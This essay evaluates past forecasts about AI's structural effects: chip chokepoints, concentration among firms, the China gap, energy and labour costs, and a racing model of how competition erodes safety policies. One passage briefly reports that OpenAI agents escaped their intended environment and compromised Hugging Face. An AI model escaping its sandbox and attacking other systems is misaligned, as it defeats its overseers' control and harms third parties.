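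Hwang's argument was a better guide to the next eight years than Lee's, though Hwang was partly right for the wrong reason. Language models needed huge amounts of computing because they learned from far more human data than any earlier system, not because simulations replaced that data. The reinforcement learning that developers added later does resemble simulation and self-play. Renting has become the norm, as he expected. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies offered 45 through an API, a connection that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's computers.

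Hwang also cautioned that new methods might reduce the need for computing power, and that worries about access to chips would push researchers to find such methods. This caution applies to China's position now. He still saw hardware as the most practical point at which to govern AI. By 2024 that idea had serious backing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which discusses it, has 19 authors from OpenAI, Cambridge and other institutions.

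### The chain of chokepoints

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines the supply chain in much more detail. It describes a process that often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders at least 70 times.

1. Engineers design the chip with special software, since nobody can draw billions of transistors by hand. They often license ready-made blocks from other firms.
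2. A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, and a manufacturer cuts it into thin discs called wafers.
3. In the factory, one tool deposits a film of material on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive layer.
4. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate. The light dissolves parts of the coating and leaves the circuit pattern.
5. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film below. Other tools clean and flatten the surface, and the process starts again, for dozens of layers in some chips.
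6. Another plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts them in protective cases and tests them.

The CSET team estimated how much each stage adds to a chip's value, and which countries' companies controlled it in 2019:

| Stage | Share of value | Largest shares | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
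| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Factory tools | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly and testing | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

In this analysis, a chokepoint is something that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies make. The best known is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A stage can be an important chokepoint even if it adds little of the supply chain's total value. Design software adds only 1.5 percent, but a country can't design an advanced chip without it. No single country controls the chain. The United States had 39 percent of the total value and its allies 53 percent, so a blockade would work only if the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan joined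 in.

A companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended ways for the United States and its allies to keep and use this advantage. That makes the analysis harder to grade, because the government CSET was advising could make it come true.

### The case that a few firms would own it

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) provides the best data on who was gaining ground in AI research. It covers 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. Ahmed and Wahed compared conferences before and after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which few researchers had expected. If access to computing power decides who can do AI research, organisations with plenty of it should have gained ground at AI conferences after 2012, but not at other conferences.

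Ahmed and Wahed used 47 conferences in other parts of computer science to estimate how many papers each group would have published at ten AI conferences if nothing had changed in 2012. They compared these estimates with the actual numbers.

| Group | Difference, in papers per conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
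| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Large companies outside technology gained nothing. The method also passed two sensible checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no jump when they substituted software-engineering conferences for the AI ones, or when they pretended the shock had come in 2009.

This is good evidence that deep learning shifted research towards rich institutions. The evidence that computing power caused the shift is weaker, because it comes from the vocabulary of the papers. The companies also had private data, and large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a study that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Most of the companies' extra papers had university co-authors, who were about six times as likely to come from a top-50 university as from one ranked 301 to 500.

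Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few corporations, and "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs". Universities that wanted to work on modern AI therefore depended on those corporations, which gained influence over what researchers studied. Whittaker warned that this left critical researchers in a "treacherous position", and that the public might never learn what harm AI did.

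The broadest claim came from the Marxist scholars Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They expected AI to become part of the basic infrastructure of capitalism, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and a few companies to control it because training needs so much data. *Cognition On Tap* (Steinhoff, 2019) described companies that hoped to sell AI as a utility, like water or electricity. The three scholars also took the possibility of human-level AI more seriously than most critics on the left, whom they accused of playing down what the technology could do. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), they saw open-source software as a corporate strategy that gives companies free programming, a place to recruit and a way to draw users to their platforms.

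### Who builds the models now

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, and universities working alone produced one. Ahmed and Wahed measured conference papers, which cost far less to produce than a leading model, so the divide at the frontier is much wider than the one they found. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models, and several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. Whittaker was right that the public would know less, though commercial secrecy explains this at least as well as pressure on critics does.

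The leading companies have changed more than the ownership argument implied. From 2014 to 2025, Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, released more notable models than anyone else. In 2025, OpenAI came first with 19, ahead of Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7. Meta released three. Anthropic didn't exist when Ahmed and Wahed wrote their paper. An analyst who expected the existing giants to lead because they owned the most computers would have missed two of the three companies with the strongest public models today.

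Both newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, relied on large technology firms, however. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, and Amazon and Google did the same for Anthropic. Nvidia chips supply more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon chips supply much of the rest. Anthropic uses chips from all three, which gives it some bargaining power, but all three depend on TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

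### Chip controls and the Chinese gap

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Hwang and the CSET team had identified the right target, but they were predicting more of what the government was already doing. Hwang described how the United States had stopped sales of processors to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015 and then blocked several purchases of chip companies. In 2020 it also cut off the Chinese company Huawei from TSMC's factories. A forecast of further controls rates about 3 for difficulty on the Arb scale.

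The effect of the controls is harder to establish. China still depends on foreign technology for advanced chips, and Huawei supplies only a small, though growing, share of the world's AI computing power. Chinese models are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long models with downloadable weights take to match earlier scores of the best proprietary ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar figure from a Mozilla study. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Sayem Ahmed, 2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months.

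Percentage estimates of the gap look even better for China but are less informative. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. A measure that falls by a third in one month probably reflects individual releases more than national capacity. Models a few points apart on a test may also differ greatly on harder work.

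If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as Crox measured, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should be about 11 months behind. The 93-day lag corresponds to having slightly more than half. Chinese developers probably have fewer chips than that implies, so they are probably making up the difference in other ways. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese companies take a leaner approach, the response to scarcity that Hwang had foreseen. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed investors in chip makers in January 2025, had trained it on a version of Nvidia's chips modified to comply with the export rules. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

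This evidence doesn't show how much more advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls. Ahmed and Wahed could compare AI conferences with 47 others, but researchers can't compare China with a version of itself that kept buying Nvidia's best chips. The controls have clearly failed to keep Chinese models years behind, but they may have delayed Chinese companies by several months or left them without the computing power to serve more customers.

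### Free weights against concentration

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against the idea that a few firms will own AI. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, modify it and run it without further permission from the developer. These models also limit what the leading companies can charge, and Tom's Hardware describes the Chinese ones as drastically cheaper to use. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to them. The main American entry in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so companies subject to the chip controls are ahead of one of the world's largest cloud providers in open-weight models.

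*Inhuman Power* answers that companies give software away when it benefits them. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and free models can bring it customers. But the company's motive makes little difference to someone who has already downloaded the weights.

Computing power remains concentrated even when models are free. A person with a free model still needs chips to run it, and a large project needs a great many. A university that downloaded a model as good as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution would still have lacked the machines to run thousands of copies at once. Making the next model is harder still, because developers released open-source training code for only four of the notable models of 2025. Hwang described this combination in 2018, with training confined to a few large facilities and the finished models spreading widely. However, he expected them to spread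 on specialised chips built into devices, and said little about companies giving them away.

The supply of free weights could also shrink, since it depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, so it wouldn't end free releases, but Beijing would gain a say over future ones. The exemption also supports Hwang's original reasoning, because a government can't usefully restrict the export of a file that people everywhere already have.

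So the ownership argument is weaker for models than for the hardware that runs them. A company that sells access to a model now has to compete with free models that are only a few months behind, while TSMC has no comparable competitor in making the most advanced AI chips.

### The grades

| | Data (Lee) | Chips (Hwang; Khan and colleagues) | Ownership (Ahmed and Wahed; Whittaker; *Inhuman Power*) |
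|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right that China would catch up; wrong so far that it would overtake | Right that chips would become the main object of rivalry | Right about companies' dominance; partly wrong about which companies, and about control of finished models |
| Mechanism | Wrong about data from phone users; right about engineers | Mostly right: chokepoints held for chips, but better methods and copying kept Chinese models close | Partly right: computing power matters most, but new methods mattered too |
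| Size | Tenfold data advantage produced no lead | Missing for the effect on models | Well measured for papers up to 2019; missing for later years |
| Timing | "Two years" was wrong | Missing | Missing |

Lee made the riskiest prediction, since he named a winner and a date. Whittaker and *Inhuman Power* made the least risky claims, because large companies already dominated AI at the time. Hwang's paper was the most useful of the group to a reader in 2018 because it explained why chips would be easier to control than research or software. That explanation still applies after several generations of models.

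## Energy, materials and hidden labour

Chips are only one of the physical things AI needs. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) followed the rest of the supply chain, from a lithium mine in Nevada to a government data centre in Utah. She concluded that AI is an extractive industry, meaning that companies take minerals, energy, data and cheap labour worldwide and leave other people with much of the harm. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied the labour in *Ghost Work* (2019) and argued that automation keeps creating new tasks for people, most of whom the public never sees.

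Both books make structural arguments about the energy, materials and labour that AI requires. These can be measured, so the arguments are easier to check than most structural arguments. Some of the best-known numbers were badly wrong, even where the argument behind them was sound.

### Mines and water

Crawford's opening example is weak. She visits the Nevada lithium mine as a place "where the stuff of AI is made", but lithium goes into batteries. By her figures, a smartphone contains about 0.3 ounces of it and a Tesla Model S about 138 pounds, about as much as 7,000 phones. Data centres use lithium batteries for backup power, but the mine illustrates the material demands of electric cars better than those of AI.

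The metals in chips are more relevant. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger report in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (2025) that Nvidia got the tantalum, tin and gold for its AI chips from 259 companies. They also cite an estimate that chips for training AI in data centres make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. Crawford describes Indonesian divers sucking tin ore from the seabed through tubes, and a lake of toxic mud in Inner Mongolia left by rare-earth refining. Most of that damage comes from making electronics in general, and AI's share was small when she wrote.

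Crawford was right about secrecy. The US National Security Agency refused to say how much water its Utah data centre used. Local journalists had heard it was 1.7 million gallons a day. In 2025, Muldoon and his co-authors found that AI supply chains were still mostly opaque. Secrecy also makes bad numbers hard to correct. After ChatGPT came out, Crawford told the Green European Journal that, according to one study, every query was like pouring half a litre of water on the ground. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), which contains the best-known estimate of this kind, gave half a litre for a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions.

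### The five-car estimate

A similar mistake made one estimate of AI's carbon emissions famous. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, ran several language models for up to a day and measured the power they drew. They multiplied this by the full training time, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads. For a large translation model, the machine drew 1.515 kilowatts for 84 hours:

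$1.515 \times 84 \times 1.58 \approx 201 \text{ kWh}$

At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, that comes to 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, about a tenth of one passenger's share of the emissions from a flight between New York and San Francisco.

Strubell and her co-authors also estimated the emissions from neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of network designs to find a better one. They arrived at 626,155 pounds, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

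Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected that figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search, so they had the records and an interest in the result. The search had used a small substitute task, but the paper describing it had not made this obvious, and Strubell's team had assumed that every candidate was trained on the full task. Their energy estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high for an average data centre. Google's chips and buildings were also more efficient than average, so the emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google's actual search.

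Crawford made a separate error when she put the carbon emissions from "running only a single NLP model" (natural language processing, or AI that works with text) at more than 660,000 pounds. Strubell's own table gave 192 pounds for training one large model, so Crawford's figure was about 3,400 times too high. She could have avoided the error using that table, without Google's correction.

Yet emissions from training the largest models soon passed even the mistaken estimate. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 in 2020 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice what Strubell had attributed to the search. The electricity was about 0.01 percent of what Google used in a year. Nvidia and Amazon had estimated that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computing went into running finished models, which outsiders find much harder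 to measure than training. The total for all data centres is therefore a better guide to AI's energy use than the figures for training single models.

### Data-centre electricity

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, projected that total to 2030 from the growth of internet traffic. In their model, electricity use rises in proportion to traffic $T$ and falls by an efficiency gain $e$ each year:

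$E_{\text{next year}} = E_{\text{this year}} \times \dfrac{T_{\text{next year}}}{T_{\text{this year}}} \times (1 - e)$

The middle scenario for data centre electricity use starts at 196 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010. Traffic grows 76-fold by 2030, while efficiency improves by 10 percent a year until 2021 and 5 percent a year after that. These gains cut electricity use per unit of traffic to about 0.198 of its 2010 level, so the 2030 total is 196 × 76 × 0.198, or about 2,950 TWh. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the published result as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5 percent of the world's electricity. The same calculation gives roughly 1,100 TWh for the best case and 8,000 TWh for the worst.

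For years the fears looked groundless. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and others counted the world's servers and their power use instead of extrapolating from traffic. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey 2020) reports that electricity use rose only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, while computing output grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Patterson and his co-authors cited this work in 2021 when they wrote that the "long-feared explosion" had not happened. The International Energy Agency (IEA) dismissed headlines about a "tsunami of data" and expected demand to stay flat until 2021. Andrae told DatacenterDynamics that he had revised his own figures down.

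Then use began to climb:

| Year | Electricity used by data centres (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 194 |
| 2018 | 205 |
| 2024 | 415 |
| 2025 | 485 |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 to 1,000 |

The first two figures are from Masanet's team and the rest are from the IEA, so the jump between 2018 and 2024 may partly reflect different methods. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* reports the 2024 figure. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh for 2030. By November 2026 the agency had raised its projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI accounts for about three quarters of the expected increase.

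The change came from demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the energy needed for each AI task as falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. But total electricity use also depends on how fast computing grows. From 2010 to 2018, computing output grew by about 26 percent a year and the electricity needed per unit fell by about 20 percent a year, so the two almost cancelled out. With the same efficiency gains, computing would have to grow by only 47 percent a year to raise electricity use by 17 percent, the increase seen in 2025. AI computing capacity has been growing much faster than that.

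Andrae and Edler's middle scenario implies growth of about 12 percent a year, so electricity use should have more than doubled by 2018, but it hardly changed. Between 2018 and 2025, the figures in the table imply growth of about 13 percent a year. Masanet's team had measured the past correctly, but anyone who assumed the trend would continue would have missed this growth. The IEA's projection for 2030 is now close to Andrae and Edler's best case, which they had thought less likely than an outcome between their best and middle cases. They were also wrong to expect internet traffic to drive the growth, because a chatbot's answer takes a great deal of computing but adds almost nothing to traffic.

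Crawford quoted the middle scenario as a fifteenfold increase by 2030. The IEA's latest projection is about five times the 2010 level.

### Why spending continued

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, thought costs would soon hold AI back. In theory, making a model $k$ times more accurate takes at least $k^2$ times as much data. They assumed that the network has to grow along with the data. The computing needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of at least $k^4$. They collected 1,058 research papers to see what had happened in practice. On ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, computing had risen with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about $2^9$, or 512, times as much computing.

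*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a magazine article by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021), estimated that past gains suggested an error rate of 5 percent by 2025, but that training such a model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They didn't expect anyone to pay that much, and concluded that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or progress would "languish".

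A prediction that researchers will either adapt or slow down can hardly fail. The claim that these limits would "soon be constraining" in many applications can be tested, and it was wrong for language models. Thompson's team thought it significant that OpenAI had spent more than $4 million on GPT-3 and then left a known mistake in place because retraining cost too much. Five years later, GPT-4.5 cost an estimated 100 times as much. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, notes that this is more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

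Thompson's team had worked out what an improvement would cost but not what it would be worth. In one of their examples, a European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system for predicting sales because it cost too much to train and run. The chain was paying for a single task by itself, whereas a developer can sell a general language model to many customers. Spread over 100 million users, $400 million is $4 each. Cotra's spending forecast held up better because she had allowed for what companies stood to gain.

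Methods also improved faster than the projection allowed for. When Thompson and his co-authors added a time trend to their analysis, they found that three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing, or about 2.15-fold a year. That is much closer to the threefold rate that Epoch AI later measured than to Cotra's 30 percent. But they treated the trend as a robustness check, doubted that it applied to the best models, and left it out of their projected costs. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reported a talk in which one of them, Gabriel Manso, said that reaching an error rate of 3 percent would now produce the same emissions as New York does in a month. Under the ninth-power rule, reaching 3 percent should take about 100 times as much computing as reaching 5 percent.

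The prediction that developers would need to adapt was partly right. They turned to smaller networks trained on more data, to reinforcement learning, and to designs that use only part of the network for each word. It is still unclear whether the spending will pay off, and the IEA warns that further growth depends on what investors expect to earn.

### From labels to specialists

Gray and Suri begin with an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. He has to send the app a photograph, and the software can't match his face to the one on file. Within moments, a worker in India compares the two pictures and decides whether he can keep driving. Once software can do a task, companies try something harder and need people to fill the new gaps, a pattern Gray and Suri call the "paradox of automation's last mile".

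In the early 2010s, AI lacked labelled data. Nearly 50,000 people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website sorted the photographs in ImageNet. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) found that the typical worker on the site earned about $2 an hour once unpaid time, such as searching for tasks, was counted.

Language models learn from unlabelled text, but developers still needed people to judge what the models wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and further training pushed the model towards answers that this network scored highly.

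OpenAI also needed examples of toxic text to build a filter for it. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing company Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. Muldoon and colleagues note that Sama's reputation also suffered when its work for Meta became public, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about such arrangements.

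As models improved, ordinary raters could no longer tell whether many answers were right, so developers started hiring specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to do financial work. These jobs can be insecure too. Wired reported in September 2025 that, during a dispute over pay and conditions, a contractor had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and edited the output of Google's AI. Raters with advanced degrees had earned between $18 and $32 an hour, depending on who hired them. Internal documents suggested that the contractor was using their ratings to train a system to do the rating automatically.

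Gray and Suri were right that the human work behind AI would move rather than disappear. Only some of it is now low-paid, though the wages of a banker in New York and a labeller in Nairobi are hard to compare because their living costs differ so much. The claim that automation will always create new tasks for people remains untested. It holds only if people remain better than AI at something developers need, and computers can already check many answers in mathematics and programming without a human rater.

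### Crawford on the limits of AI

Crawford's best-known line is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The first half sums up her argument about materials and labour. She explained the second half in the Green European Journal interview, calling language models "statistical probability and analysis at scale" and very different from human intelligence. That is a defensible description of how the models work but a poor guide to what they can do, since a system trained to predict text can still help solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

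In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford described the heavy use of computing as a way "to create incremental efficiencies", which made the environmental damage look plainly unjustified. The gains since then have been far more than incremental. People who expected only small improvements from AI would also have struggled to foresee why companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Her low opinion of the technology therefore weakened her account of its harms, because the demand for electricity and labour came from the models' usefulness.

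She did revise her view of the technology's importance, and told her interviewer that she had seen nothing like language models since the creation of the web. She also asked whether AI would reach a plateau because of "what the planet can sustain". So far the tightest limits have been industrial. In late 2026 the IEA listed slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the constraints. Companies can relieve most of those by building more, which would add to the environmental harm she described.

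### The grades

| | Crawford | Gray and Suri | Andrae and Edler | Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right that AI's use of energy and human labour would grow; wrong that its benefits would be incremental | Right | Wrong to 2018, right since | Right that costs would soar; wrong that they would soon hold AI back |
| Mechanism | Right about scale and secrecy; weak on minerals | Right so far: harder tasks created new human work | Wrong: computing for AI drove the growth, not traffic | Partly right: gains took more computing, but better methods and wide sales made it affordable |
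| Size | Quoted emissions about 3,400 times too high; quoted growth in electricity about three times too high | Missing | Middle case about three times too high; best case close to current projections | $100 billion model untested, because nobody tried to build it |
| Timing | Missing | Missing | Growth came several years late | "Soon" was wrong |

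## Competition between developers and its effect on safety

Several researchers warned before 2022 that competition between AI developers would make AI more dangerous. A developer that takes extra time over safety may lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious developers have a reason to cut precautions. The argument doesn't depend on what AI can do in any given year, which makes it one of the most purely structural in the sample.

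### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. (A journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), followed three years later.) Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's ability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that ability matters much more than corner-cutting.
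- $s$ is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- $e$ is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$ and a disaster at 0.

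Suppose two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. Both start with safety at 0.8, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. Its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to fail, but that matters only in the half of cases where the team wins, so it loses 0.005. The net gain gives each team a reason to keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen to 50 percent.

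Armstrong and his co-authors call this stopping point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows anyone's ability, it lies at

$s = \dfrac{\mu}{e\,n}$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. They derived similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

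| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes the risk of cutting precautions. When all abilities are public, the leader has to cut precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, $e$. With full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one ahead by 0.6 chooses 0.6.

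Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own ability, $\mu$ is 5 and $e$ is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The results depend heavily on $\mu$ and $e$, which nobody knows how to measure. In the two-team example, doubling $\mu$ removes the risk and halving it raises the risk to 75 percent. The model also ends when the first team finishes, so there is no second place and no later round in which a team could learn from a near miss. It assumes that cutting precautions always makes a team faster and that safety never helps it win customers. It also assumes that a team that takes every precaution faces no risk, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the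 company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. All the danger in the model comes from rivalry, because a team without rivals would take every precaution.

### When caution is the rational choice

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make a company choose caution anyway. They named five conditions, which fit into one inequality. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability $p$. Being careful is the better choice if

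$p\,B + (1 - p)\,A > p\,X + (1 - p)\,H$

Here $B$ is what the company gets if both are careful, $A$ if it alone is careful, $X$ if it alone is hasty and $H$ if both are hasty. Each condition changes one term:

- **High trust** raises $p$.
- **Shared upside** raises $B$.
- **Low exposure** raises $A$, so that being careful alone costs less.
- **Low advantage** lowers $X$, so that exploiting a careful rival gains less.
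- **Shared downside** lowers $H$.

With $B = 6$, $A = 0$, $X = 8$ and $H = 2$, haste is better by 2 whatever the value of $p$, so even complete trust wouldn't help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which the AI race is usually compared. If a law or contract reduces $X$ to 5, caution is better once $p$ is above two thirds. Meetings between chief executives can therefore do little until something reduces the gain from cheating.

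Askell and her co-authors were more hopeful than the racing model implies, partly because they thought people often overestimate how far developers' interests conflict. The two papers also seem to disagree about information, since trust is hard to build between teams that know nothing about each other, but Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged that secrecy could hinder agreements. A company could in principle let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how capable its next model is.

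### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked beyond accidents and misuse partly because of cases like nuclear deterrence, which AI could destabilize even if every system worked as designed and nobody meant any harm. They wanted analysts to ask whether AI creates new trade-offs between safety and performance or makes competition look winner-take-all, which are two assumptions of the racing model.

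Structural risks and accidents can overlap. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an accident, but it would also have been a structural failure if OpenAI had run the agents before securing the environment because it feared falling behind. There is no public evidence of that.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within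 two years.

In the racing model, OpenAI's promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and companies are now so close together that each can believe it is ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, and the company was still competing with Anthropic. The one notable merger of leading laboratories, between Google Brain and DeepMind, reduced the number of teams, but its purpose was to compete harder.

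### What the companies changed

Developers' safety policies are the strongest written evidence of competitive pressure. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, and each one describes which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Changes to testing schedules are weak evidence for or against the racing argument. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full round of tests every three months. One round finished three days late, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining in its list of policy revisions (2026) that it wanted to avoid rushed tests. That made testing less frequent but possibly more thorough. OpenAI was releasing models faster, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", alongside slower examinations by experts. Neither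 text gives the number of days testers had with any model, which is what the racing argument is about.

The clauses about rivals are stronger evidence. In the same April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even with those conditions, the clause makes one company's precautions depend partly on another's, as in the model.

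In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The commitment was in the company's original policy, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that it survived every revision up to version 2.2. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing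 ahead".

This is nearly the argument that Armstrong and his co-authors made in 2013, and Anthropic, a leading developer, has now given it as the reason for withdrawing a safety promise. But Anthropic added that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a future race in which caution would make it lose its position.

An appendix to the policy follows the model even more closely. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable AI model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. If neither condition holds, the appendix doesn't require a delay, though Anthropic later clarified that it might pause anyway.

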